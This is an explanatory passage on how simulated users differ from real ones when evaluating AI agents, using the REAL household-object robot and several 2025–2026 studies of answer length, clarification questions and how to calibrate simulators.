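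*Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* includes a similar comparison for REAL, an agent that fetches and moves household objects. REAL completed 29 of 50 tasks with a simulated user and 27 with real users, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the simulated user's answers averaged 30.2 words, while the real users' averaged 4.3, and some tasks failed because a short answer did not single out the target. For example, "The white donut, please" is ambiguous if two donuts are white. The agent then has to detect the ambiguity and ask again, and a simulated user who writes 30-word answers gives it little practice at that.

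The simulated user in REAL also has access to the agent's observations and past actions, so the two always share context. On a physical robot, the agent completed 11 of 20 tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions and 36 of 40 other tasks. It asked 0.55 questions per ambiguous task, fewer than on the others.

Studies of software assistants disagree on how simulated users differ from real ones. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found that simulated users wrote much longer messages over fewer turns, which is consistent with REAL's result. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users wrote messages about as long as people's but asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for people. In *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025), which tested an assistant that collected facts from colleagues, people wrote slightly longer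 replies than the simulated colleagues and asked for clarification more often.

Researchers therefore have to compare each simulated user with real people doing the same task instead of applying one standard correction. They can then fix some of the differences through the prompt, as *Lost in Simulation* did by telling simulated users to be less polite. Limiting answers to about five words would be an easy way to test how much REAL's agent depends on long answers. Other habits are harder to imitate. According to the REAL paper, real users may add a new goal halfway through a task or hint at what they want without saying it, and its simulated user does neither.
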